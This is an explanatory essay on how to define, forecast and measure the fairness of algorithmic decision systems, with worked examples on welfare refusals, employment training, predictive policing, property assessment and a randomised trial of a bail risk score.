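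In this proof, detecting harm means showing that there must be some harm. The proof does not imply that both approaches find the same amount of harm or recommend the same treatment. In Richens and colleagues' example, a trial could not show that either treatment harmed anyone, but a doctor who knew about the allergy and gave extra weight to deaths caused by treatment would still choose treatment 1.

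### Giving harm extra weight

Richens and colleagues allow for such a preference by subtracting λ times the harm from a person's utility, where λ measures how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid causing harm. They apply this to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, and find that a lower dose could reduce estimated harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

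The sacrifice can be larger. Suppose treatment 2 improves, so that it cures 85% of patients and kills 15%. Half of those it kills, 7.5% of all patients, would have survived untreated. With λ equal to 1, treatment 2 scores 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, while treatment 1 still scores 0.80. A doctor who follows the scores will choose treatment 1, and 50 more patients in every 1,000 will die than with treatment 2.

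Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) object that policies of this kind generally lead to more deaths in order to avoid a harm that nobody can observe. Patients almost never learn whether they would have survived the other treatment, so no one can check whether a policy achieved its aim. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided".

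The statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil make a similar objection using Russian roulette. Giving enough extra weight to avoiding harm can lead you to prefer a one-in-six chance of death to a one-in-seven chance. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, accept that this is absurd in roulette but apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail. With bail, 86% of defendants avoid rearrest before trial, compared with 83% of those released. If a defendant's outcomes under bail and release are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge who thinks it is twice as bad for the state to cause a rearrest as to fail to prevent one would release the defendant, which seems reasonable.

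Whether the judge's values lead to that choice depends heavily on the independence assumption. Without that assumption, the share of defendants who are rearrested because of bail could be anywhere from 0% to 14%. If it is 0%, the same judge should impose bail.

The housing agency faces the same difficulty but can do more about it. Suppose it considers a new refusal twice as bad as a new approval is good. New approvals in group 2 exceed new refusals by ten percentage points, so the system is an improvement for the group only if new refusals are below 10%. The refusal rates are consistent with anything from 0% to 30%, so they are not enough to show whether it is. But the agency can put the same file through both processes, whereas a patient's outcome can be observed under only one treatment. The objection that nobody can observe the comparison is therefore weaker for decisions than for their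 outcomes.

Counting winners and losers creates another problem when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, illustrate it with three hypothetical ways to manage latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active:

| Option | Results, with their rank from 1 (worst) to 6 (best) |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth die (1); five-sixths still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
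| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); half recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3); one-sixth recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But at least two-thirds would be better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever the new option helped at least as many patients as it hurt could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than at the start. An agency that compares each new system only with the previous one runs the same risk.

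Sawant and Stensrud would avoid the circle by assigning each result a value and comparing averages. If each result's value is its rank, all three options average 3.5. Koch and colleagues agree that comparing options in pairs can produce circles, but they prove that a decision-maker can give harm extra weight and still have consistent preferences, as long as those preferences cover a person's potential outcomes under all the options together.

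### Removing the attribute or removing the algorithm

Courts often ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" something the defendant did. In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua distinguish two such tests for automated decisions. The first is whether the decision would have been the same if the person's protected attribute had been different, and the second is whether it would have been the same without the algorithm. For the woman who applied for rent support, the first test compares the decision she received with the one she would have received as a member of group 1. The second compares it with the one she would have received if an official had handled her claim.

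Binkyte and colleagues see courts moving towards the second test, partly because algorithms are hard to inspect. They cite *Loomis*, a challenge to the use of COMPAS in sentencing, and *Pickett*, a case about DNA-matching software. Experts in *Pickett* testified that reverse-engineering the software could take up to eight and a half years. In both cases, the courts relied on general expert opinion that the tools were reliable.

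Their own proposal does not require access to the algorithm's code. An auditor estimates the total effect of the protected attribute on the old human decisions, TE(officials), and on the system's decisions, TE(system), and then calculates

Δ = TE(system) − TE(officials).

Suppose the gaps in the housing example are entirely causal, so that belonging to group 2 instead of group 1 raises the chance of refusal by 20 points under the officials and ten under the system. Δ is then −10 points. Binkyte and colleagues call this mitigation. Their other labels would apply if the system refused different shares of group 2:

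| System refuses, group 1 / group 2 | Effect of belonging to group 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 45% | 25 points | Amplification |
| 20% / 40% | 20 points | Match |
| 20% / 30% | 10 points | Mitigation |
| 20% / 20% | 0 points | Neutralization |
| 20% / 15% | −5 points | Reversal |

If the officials' decisions show no effect but the system's decisions do, the result is called a "spurious disparity". If neither set of decisions shows an effect, there is no disparity.

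The labels describe how an effect changes, not whether the change is good or bad. Binkyte and colleagues illustrate this with simulated hiring data in which human decisions give political liberals a small overall advantage. The model they call fairer increases that advantage, so the change is labeled amplification. They note that a court might see this as either a correction or an overcorrection.

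The metric also misses changes that matter to claimants. A system that refused 50% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 would still count as mitigation, although both groups would be much worse off than under the officials. Individual decisions may also differ even when the system's refusal rates match the officials'. The system could refuse 40% of group 2, as the officials did, but an entirely different 40%. The decision would then change for 80% of the group, and Δ would still be zero. The metric therefore cannot show whether an official would have approved the woman's claim, which is the question under the second legal test.

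### When a system repeats an old injustice

Now suppose the system refuses exactly the same people as the officials did, including 40% of group 2. Only 20% of that group do not qualify, so at least 20% of the group qualify but get nothing. The officials would have refused them too, so the system harms nobody if the officials are the baseline.

Philosophers know this difficulty from cases in which a second wrongdoer is waiting. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the simple comparative account implies that Alice did not harm him. Richens and colleagues respond by separating the direct harm of Alice's theft from its overall effect. To find the direct harm, they imagine that Alice does not steal the clubs, while holding fixed the fact that Eve did not steal them. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft harmed him.

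The same reasoning applies to the agency. If we imagine that the system approves a qualified claimant, and do not bring the officials back to refuse her claim, she gets the money, so the refusal harms her directly. The refusal also fails the first legal test when applied to the group as a whole, because belonging to group 2 still raises the chance of refusal by 20 points.

Binkyte and colleagues treat a match as a sign that the source of discrimination may lie in the institution rather than the algorithm. This may be a fair defence for the company that supplied the system, if it promised nothing better, but it does not help the agency, which employed the officials and now uses the system. Alice can at least say that Eve is someone else, but the agency would be excusing one of its own wrongs by saying that it would otherwise have committed another.

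So a system that matches the old results can make things no worse and still wrong the people it refuses. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the system that refuses 30% of group 2. It halves the old gap, but at least 10% of the group qualify for rent support and are still refused it. The agency owes them that support, however badly its officials treated them before.

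## Can the effects be forecast before a system is used?

A housing agency can count how many people its officials refused last year, but it has to forecast how many a new system would refuse and what would then happen to them. Developers usually test fairness on records from before the system influenced any decision. A system that passes can fail the same test a year later, because its scores have changed how officials treat people.

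### When training makes the score wrong

Suppose an employment office has never offered training. Its clients include 100 women and 100 men with a risk score of 60%, and another 100 women and 100 men with a score of 20%. In the old files, the score is calibrated for both groups. The office then trains everyone with a score of 60%, which lowers the risk to 40% for the women it trains and to 50% for the men.

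| | Before training, each group | After training, women | After training, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployed, among those scored 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Long-term unemployed, among those scored 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 43% | 38% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 33% | 29% |

An auditor would now find that the score overestimates risk, especially for women, and that both error rates are higher for women than for men. The extra false positives are people whom training kept out of long-term unemployment, and there are more of them among women because training helped women more. To an auditor who didn't know this, the model would look bad and biased against women.

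Refitting the model to the new files could undo the benefit. The trained women would get a score of 40% and the men 50%. If the office later had to cut places, it would give the remaining ones to the men first, although the women's risk without training is still 60%.

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that this is a general problem. They assume that the population stays exactly the same, including everyone's potential outcomes, and that only the decisions change. Among people who are alike in everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, let π be the share who get the treatment. Then

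P(Y = 1) = (1 − π) × P(Y(0) = 1) + π × P(Y(1) = 1).

A new system changes π and therefore how often the outcome occurs, which in turn changes the error rates and the meaning of each score. If these change by different amounts in two groups, a system that treated the groups equally on the old data will no longer treat them equally.

Zezulka and Genin overstate this result when they write that meeting such a criterion before deployment "necessitates" violating it afterwards. If training had lowered both groups' risk to 45%, a score of 60% would be too high by the same amount for women and men. Their earlier paper, *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023), says only that a violation is virtually certain. Even that is true only if the effects differ between groups, which they often will.

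Mishler and Dalmasso give an example about home loans. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners, and a loan multiplies the odds by ten. A model that looks only at income predicts that low-income applicants will not buy a home. When lenders approve 30% of these applicants, the prediction is right for about 55% of them in both groups the example compares. If lenders try to help the disadvantaged group by approving 90% of its low-income applicants, the prediction is right for only about 24% of them.

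Some fairness criteria that hold before a system is deployed still hold afterward. Demographic parity does, because it compares predictions between groups and ignores outcomes. So do criteria that compare a prediction with what would happen under a fixed decision, such as refusing the loan. (These differ from counterfactual fairness, which involves hypothetically changing the person's group.) Mishler and Dalmasso recommend the fixed-decision criteria, but these are harder to check after deployment because nobody sees what would have happened to borrowers without their loans. They also cannot distinguish between two offices that use the same score in opposite ways.

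### Good predictions and worse care

Accuracy after deployment can also be a sign of harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops giving it to the patients who benefit most.

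Suppose 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy, while 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 30% without it. The gap in survival between the two groups is 20 percentage points when everyone is treated, and 40 under the new policy, which leaves patients with fast-growing tumours untreated. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because the policy has lowered survival in the group for which the model already predicted worse outcomes.

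Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider a model that replaces a policy of treating everyone or no one. They prove that if the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it does not change outcomes. Either patients get the same treatment as before, or the treatment has no effect on those whose treatment changes. A hospital that monitors only its model's accuracy might therefore keep a harmful policy or abandon a helpful one.

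### Comparing before and after

Zezulka and Genin's comparison of inequality before and after deployment, which they call prospective fairness, requires a forecast of the outcomes themselves.

In the causal graph for the period before deployment, the score affects no other variable. The graph for the period after deployment adds an arrow from the score to the decision, so a fairness constraint on the score can change who gets training and, through that, who finds work.

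Adding an arrow is different from the intervention do(D = 1), which trains everyone. An office that adopts a risk score still trains only some people, so knowing what would happen if it trained everyone is not enough to forecast the effects of adopting the score.

The forecast for a group a combines three quantities:

P_post(Y = 1 | a) = Σ P_pre(Y = 1 | a, x, d) × P_pre(x | a) × P_post(d | a, x).

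The sum covers every combination of features x and decision d. The first quantity is how often people with those features became long-term unemployed after that decision, and the second is how common those features are in the group. Both come from old records. The third is how often the new policy would make that decision about people with those features, and it comes from the plan.

Suppose half of an employment office's female clients have been unemployed before. Their risk of long-term unemployment is 50% with training and 70% without, while the other women's is 25% with training and 30% without. The office now trains a fifth of each group, so 47.5% of women become long-term unemployed. If it gave all of these training places to women who had been unemployed before, it would train 40% of them, and the forecast rate for all women would fall to 46%. Repeating the calculation for men gives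 the forecast gap between women and men.

Zezulka and Genin prove that the formula is correct under five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | What happens to people after a decision is their potential outcome under that decision | "Training" means a six-month course at one office and a single afternoon at another |
| Unconfoundedness | The records include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome | Caseworkers favour clients who seem motivated, but never write that down |
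| No unprecedented decisions | People with the same features have received the same decision before | The new policy sends women to a programme that only men have attended |
| Stable effects | Each programme works as well as before for people with the same features | Training only moves people ahead of others in the queue for jobs, so it stops working when everyone has it |
| No feedback | The same mix of people becomes unemployed | Programmes change people's work histories, and some of those people later lose their jobs again |

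The office can check its records for unprecedented decisions, but the records won't show whether caseworkers relied on something they leave out. Full automation would remove this problem from future decisions, but the estimates would still come from people's past decisions. The example under "stable effects" is a case of interference, because one person's training reduces another's chance of a job.

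Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that the last condition is, strictly speaking, false. They hope the error is small because far more people are employed than are looking for work, so former clients make up a small part of the workforce.

The formula also needs an accurate account of how caseworkers will use the score. In the pilot that Liu and colleagues described, caseworkers mostly ignored the tool's recommendations, so a forecast that assumed they would follow the tool's advice would have been wrong even if all five conditions held.

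### A simulation with Swiss records

Zezulka and Genin apply the method to the Swiss records from 2003, simulating policies for 32,148 people in the German-speaking cantons. Almost three-quarters of these people had not attended any programme. Vocational and computer courses lowered the estimated risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average. Job search programmes, which were much more common, raised it by about three points.

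The simulation compares two ways of ordering the queue. The Flemish-style policy starts with the people at highest risk. The Austrian-style policy starts with those between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk and puts everyone else at the back in random order. Each person then gets either the programme with the largest estimated benefit that still has room, or a random one. These two assignment rules represent caseworkers who are very good at matching people to programmes and caseworkers who have no skill at it.

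Zezulka and Genin also vary the risk score. One version has no fairness constraint, one approximately satisfies demographic parity, and one approximately satisfies equal opportunity, which requires the model to identify equal shares of the women and the men who will become long-term unemployed. The table shows simulated rates for women and men, with the gap in percentage points. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

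| Policy | Existing number of places: women / men | Gap | Five times as many places: women / men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy in 2003 | 43.6% / 39.7% | 3.9 | | |
| Highest risk first, best programme | 40.4% / 37.2% | 3.2 | 35.1% / 34.2% | 0.9 |
| The same, with demographic parity | 40.8% / 36.8% | 3.9 | 36.0% / 33.3% | 2.6 |
| The same, with equal opportunity | 40.9% / 36.8% | 4.1 | 36.2% / 33.2% | 3.0 |
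| Middle risk first, best programme | 40.5% / 37.1% | 3.4 | 35.3% / 34.1% | 1.2 |
| Highest risk first, random programme | 42.1% / 38.5% | 3.6 | 39.5% / 37.3% | 2.2 |

The fairness constraints make the gap wider than it would be without them. Women have higher risk scores on average, so a policy that starts with the highest scores gives them more of the useful places. The constraints make women's scores more like men's, so some women lose priority. With the existing number of places, equal opportunity leaves a slightly wider gap than the actual policy did, although both women and men do better than they did in 2003.

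Zezulka and Genin also say that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall, but their figures don't support this. With the existing places, the overall rate is 38.6% with or without a constraint. With five times as many places, it is 34.6% without a constraint and 34.5% with either one. In this simulation, the constraints affect who benefits but have almost no effect on the overall rate.

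Giving places first to people at the highest risk leads to the same overall rate as giving them first to people with middling prospects, and leaves a slightly smaller gap. The results therefore don't support the Austrian argument that concentrating on the middle group is more efficient. Matching people to the right programme matters more. Assigning programmes by estimated benefit instead of at random lowers the overall rate from 40.0% to 38.6% with the existing number of places, and from 38.3% to 34.6% with five times as many.

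The forecast probably makes this matching look more effective than it is. Zezulka and Genin use the same estimates to choose each person's programme and to predict the result, so if they overestimate a programme's benefit, they will assign too many people to it and also overestimate how much it helps them. They acknowledge that they have not accounted for uncertainty in these estimates. For the figures with five times as many places, they also assume that a computer course would be just as useful if far more jobseekers had taken one.

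Zezulka and Genin accept that fairness constraints won't always widen a gap. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) gives a condition under which a fairer policy that looks more costly to the decision-maker on old data does at least as well on both cost and fairness once its effects on people are included. The policy's benefits must offset its initial cost without erasing its advantage in fairness. For example, a bank might lose money at first by lending to more people from a poor group, then recover it if the loans make those people better able to repay. An institution still has to estimate those benefits for its own case.

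### Decisions that shape later data

Feedback is a larger problem in policing than in the Swiss simulation, because police create many of the records that later guide them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. The chance of visiting a neighbourhood equals its share of all recorded crimes, and the officer can record a crime only in the neighbourhood visited.

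Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other. The second neighbourhood has about 52% of the crime, but in the long run it gets virtually all the patrols. Each recorded crime makes another visit to the same neighbourhood more likely, and crime in the neighbourhood without patrols goes unrecorded, so the imbalance is never corrected. Even if crime is equally common in both places, the process doesn't reliably divide patrols equally. If each neighbourhood starts with one recorded crime, its long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from none to all.

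Residents' reports of crime reduce the problem, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is sent. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if reports and the officer's own discoveries have equal weight, the second neighbourhood ends up with about 54% of patrols, close to its share of crime. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, it gets about 62%. These figures assume that residents of both neighbourhoods report crime equally readily. If they don't, the reports are biased too. Ensign and colleagues show that changing which records enter the system can prevent the runaway loop.

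A forecast should also account for feedback in the method the new system would replace. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore. It compared PredPol, a commercial predictive system, with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers where recorded crime is densest. The simulations covered eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting rates.

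Both methods produced feedback. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the most crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But by the last day, the hot-spot method that used a longer crime history was detecting the most crime in six. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster than hot-spot policing's and might be worse in the long run. On one measure, though, the hot-spot method that used only the last month's records changed fastest in most settings. A forecast for one month could therefore favour a different system from a forecast for several years.

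The direction of the bias was also unexpected. Lum and Isaac's earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland had found that PredPol would repeatedly send officers to minority neighbourhoods, but in some of the Baltimore simulations, White neighbourhoods got too many police. A city therefore cannot assume that another city's results will apply to it.

### The same values in a changing market

A system's fairness can change even if its outputs stay the same and do not affect the data. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied property assessments in Cook County, Illinois. The county estimates each home's value to set its property tax and normally keeps the estimate for three years. Liu considers the tax fair if homes that would sell for the same price have the same assessed value. But the county assessed cheaper homes at a larger share of their price, so their owners paid a higher effective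 tax rate.

Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $500,000 home at $400,000. If the cheaper home's price rises to $150,000 and the other's stays the same, both assessments are 80% of the price, and the unfairness has disappeared without the county changing either assessment. If the cheaper home's price then falls, the unfairness will return.

In Chicago's southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another in the same township was assessed about 27% lower relative to its price. Over the next few years, prices rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, and the difference shrank to about 23% while the 2017 assessments were still in force.

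The county then introduced a machine-learning system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. In Chicago it removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes, but it had no detectable effect on this in either set of suburbs. The northern assessments had already been much more accurate than Chicago's, which left less to correct. In the southern suburbs, rising prices had already corrected part of the over-assessment. The boom then stalled in 2023, and the new values, which reflected the earlier increases, were too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had risen fastest.

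The county changed its data and procedures along with its model, so the improvement in Chicago may not be due to the model alone. Liu also does not establish why the southern assessments did not become more accurate in 2023. But the comparison shows that success in one place and year is weak evidence of success in another, even when the same office uses the same system.

Zezulka and Genin argue that a recession would not undermine their method, because they want to know the effect of a policy with other things equal. That is reasonable, but the effect may itself depend on those other things. An office that makes its forecast in a boom and adopts the system in a recession may be relying on an effect that training had only during the boom.

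Laws that require fairness audits usually schedule them at set times or when the system changes. New York City, for example, requires an annual audit of automated hiring tools. Liu suggests that a county could instead order an audit when prices in cheap and expensive neighbourhoods start to diverge. Nobody has yet tested whether this would work better than a fixed schedule.

### What a forecast can support

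A forecast is most useful for comparing plans under the same assumptions. The Swiss simulation gives a good reason to doubt that concentrating on people with middling prospects is more efficient, because that plan has no advantage even when programmes work as estimated and caseworkers choose them well. It also shows that an office should calculate who would lose a training place before adding a fairness constraint to its scores.

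The size of an improvement is less certain. With five times as many places, the simulated rate of long-term unemployment falls from 41.4% to 34.6%. If one other jobseeker missed out on a job for every two people the programmes helped, the reduction would be 3.4 percentage points instead of 6.8. The effect on the gender gap would depend on whether women or men missed out on those jobs. An office can publish calculations like this before it decides, to show which assumptions matter most.

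A small trial beforehand can test whether a course helps the people who take it, but not whether it will still help when thousands take it, how caseworkers will treat the score once it is routine, or whether the next clients will resemble the last ones. The office can learn these things only after deployment, and only if it tracks what happens to people as well as the score's accuracy. Zezulka and Genin therefore recommend designing a policy so that researchers can evaluate it later, for example by assigning some course places at random.

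## How can a system's effect on people be measured?

An employment office that has used a risk score for a year can count how many women and men became long-term unemployed, but it has to estimate how many would have done so under the old procedure. With that procedure as the baseline, the quantity to measure is

effect on the gap = (women's rate − men's rate, with the system) − (women's rate − men's rate, without it).

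Suppose 44% of women and 40% of men would have become long-term unemployed under the old procedure, compared with 39% and 38% with the score. The gap falls from four percentage points to one, so the effect on the gap is −3 points. Subtracting the effect on men (−2 points) from the effect on women (−5 points) gives the same answer. Measuring an effect on a gap therefore requires measuring two effects and comparing them, which takes much more data than measuring one.

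### Trials, cut-offs and lenient judges

The most direct method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whose caseworkers see the score. The two groups of clients are then alike on average, among both women and men, so any difference in their outcomes beyond chance is the effect of showing caseworkers the score. This effect includes whatever caseworkers do with the score, even if they ignore it. Researchers should compare all the clients in each group, not just those whose caseworkers followed the score, because caseworkers may follow it mainly in easy cases.

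Institutions sometimes refuse to randomise. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report on a workshop of computer scientists, economists and legal experts, acknowledges that people may find randomising repugnant and suggests using score cut-offs instead. If an office trains everyone with a risk above 60%, clients at 59% and 61% are nearly alike, but only those at 61% get training. A sudden change in outcomes at the cut-off is the effect of training on people near it. This method, called regression discontinuity, does not measure the effect of training on clients with a risk of 90%. It also does not measure the effects of adopting the score, such as whether trainees are chosen better than when caseworkers chose them, because the office uses the score for people on both sides of the cut-off.

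Some courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and police rearrest 20 of them. A stricter judge releases 60 of every 100, and police rearrest 14. The two judges' defendants are alike on average, so the lenient judge's 20 extra releases account for the six extra rearrests, a rate of 30%. The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the stricter judge releases, and that judges influence rearrests only by deciding whom to release. The result applies only to defendants the judges disagree about, so it can't show what would happen if courts released the defendants that even the most lenient judge jails.

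Comparing outcomes before and after an institution adopts a system is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. But they warn that such tools often arrive alongside other reforms to prosecution and bail, which could account for much of such a fall.

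### A trial of a bail score

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which they believe was the first real-world trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases people on a promise to return, without a deposit. Court staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even.

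In the first 1,891 cases that Imai and colleagues analysed, the judge gave signature bonds to about 75% of people whether or not the PSA was available. There were tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results from 30 months of cases and two more years of follow-up. Court officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored five out of six for new crime, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%, mainly because more of them had to pay bail of up to $500. But 28% of people in cases with the PSA committed a new crime, compared with 27% in cases without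 it. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

They offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have been poor at distinguishing high-risk people from low-risk people in Dane County. Bail itself may also have made little difference, in which case even a perfectly accurate score could do little good. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the PSA changed 6% of bail decisions without singling out these people, it would change the behaviour of only about three people in 1,000.

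### Mistakes that nobody can see

If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake appears in the records, but nobody finds out if a judge imposes bail on someone who would have behaved well without it. The decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe, which they call the selective labels problem. Banks face it too, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan.

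*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a trial can measure a change in the number of invisible mistakes without counting them. People who would commit no new crime on a signature bond make up the same share of both arms, apart from chance differences, because chance decides which cases have a score. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which is the right decision, or cash bail, which is a mistake. If the share correctly given signature bonds is one percentage point higher in one arm, the share mistakenly given cash bail must be one point lower in that arm.

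Applying this argument to the counts that Imai and colleagues report gives the following results:

| Share of all cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (mistake) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail, but would have committed no new crime (mistake) | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 points |

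The total share of mistakes falls by about 1.7 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about six, so the change could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who use a more elaborate estimator, also find no significant change.

The argument assumes that a score affects people only through the judge's decision. It would fail if hearing their scores from judges changed how defendants behaved. It also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would commit the same crime on cash bail. Counting only the crimes that cash bail would prevent requires stronger assumptions, because it means comparing what the same person would do under each decision.

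The trial had no arm in which the PSA made the decisions alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well it would have done. For missed court dates and violent crime, the range still showed that the PSA would have made more mistakes than the judge, especially by recommending bail for people who did not need it.

Some researchers have tried to estimate mistakes without observing any outcomes. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, studied 1,990 defendants in a Virginia county without data on who reoffended or missed a court date. They treated a risk tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect measurements of who would have done either. Among defendants who would have done neither, they estimated that judges detained 39.7% of white defendants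 and 51.4% of Black defendants. The overall detention rates, 45.0% for white defendants and 59.5% for Black defendants, come directly from the records. But the estimate of how many of those detentions were mistakes depends on the model's equations and cannot be checked against recorded outcomes.

### What judges and recruiters do with advice

Officials who see a recommendation can reject it, and those who never see it may make the same decision anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the Dane County judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations in both arms:

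| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision as the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. The judge agreed with the recommendation three-quarters of the time when it was shown (right-hand column), but most of this agreement would have happened without it (left-hand column). Someone who saw only the right-hand column might mistake all of the agreement for the PSA's influence.

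Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in courts and concluded that their effects on bail and sentencing have been modest at most. The largest predicted gains come from simulations. One simulation of bail decisions suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. It used the random assignment of defendants to judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the simulation assumed that the algorithm made the decisions, and real judges can override an algorithm.

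Researchers who pooled 22 observational studies of courts and agencies that had adopted risk tools found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give more weight to the Dane County trial.

Overrides can also create disparities. Judges in Virginia receive a risk assessment at sentencing. When they departed from its advice, they tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants and more lenient ones to defendants who were employed or married. The tool's influence also declined over time.

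But some judges do better than the algorithm. A study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, found that the more successful judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The less successful ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address was a poor predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, but the findings suggest that a rule against overrides would prevent some judges' mistakes while also keeping other judges from correcting the algorithm's.

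Research on recruiters also shows why it matters how people use advice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer to women and men than those from AI matching alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations before searching for more candidates. The study measured whom recruiters viewed, clicked on and contacted, which may differ from whom employers hired. Unless recruiters were randomly assigned to a method, differences between the recruiters or the jobs could explain part of the result.

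*Better Together* (2025) reports two hiring experiments in which employers chose finalists using either AI interviews or résumés. The pass rate in the final interview was about 20 percentage points higher for finalists chosen with AI interviews, which is good evidence that these interviews helped employers find people who would pass. However, an average pass rate does not show whether AI interviews changed the gap between groups. The same 20-point rise could occur with more job offers for women or with fewer.

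### When one case affects another

Most trials of risk scores randomise cases, so they assume that a score in one case does not affect the decision in another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) questions this assumption because decision-makers tend to apply consistent policies across cases. Seeing scores in some cases could therefore change how a judge decides the others, which would be a form of interference.

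Suppose a judge who releases 60% of defendants joins an experiment that provides scores in only some cases. After seeing the scores, the judge comes to believe that many defendants are safer than they look, and releases 70% of defendants in cases with a score and 66% in cases without one. Comparing the two groups will give an effect of four percentage points, although the true effect of introducing the scores is ten.

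Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising judges, so that each sees scores in every case or in none. That requires more cases, because decisions by the same judge resemble one another. If each judge hears 100 cases and the correlation between two outcomes from the same judge is 0.05, the trial needs about six times as many cases (1 + 99 × 0.05). In Dane County the early data came from a single judge, so randomising judges was impossible. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to make the assumption more plausible by using only first-arrest cases, and they cite evidence consistent with the assumption. But a judge could still learn from one defendant's score and apply the lesson to another.

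Scarce resources cause a different kind of interference, which can make a useless system look helpful. Suppose an employment office has 100 training places for 200 clients, and half the clients are in each arm of a trial. Without scores, each arm would get 50 places. In the trial, caseworkers see scores for only one arm, and because some of its clients have high scores, they give that arm 60 places and the other 40. If training lowers any client's risk of unemployment by ten percentage points, unemployment falls by one point in the first arm and rises by one point in the second. The trial will show an improvement of two points, although total unemployment has not changed.

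### How many people does a trial need?

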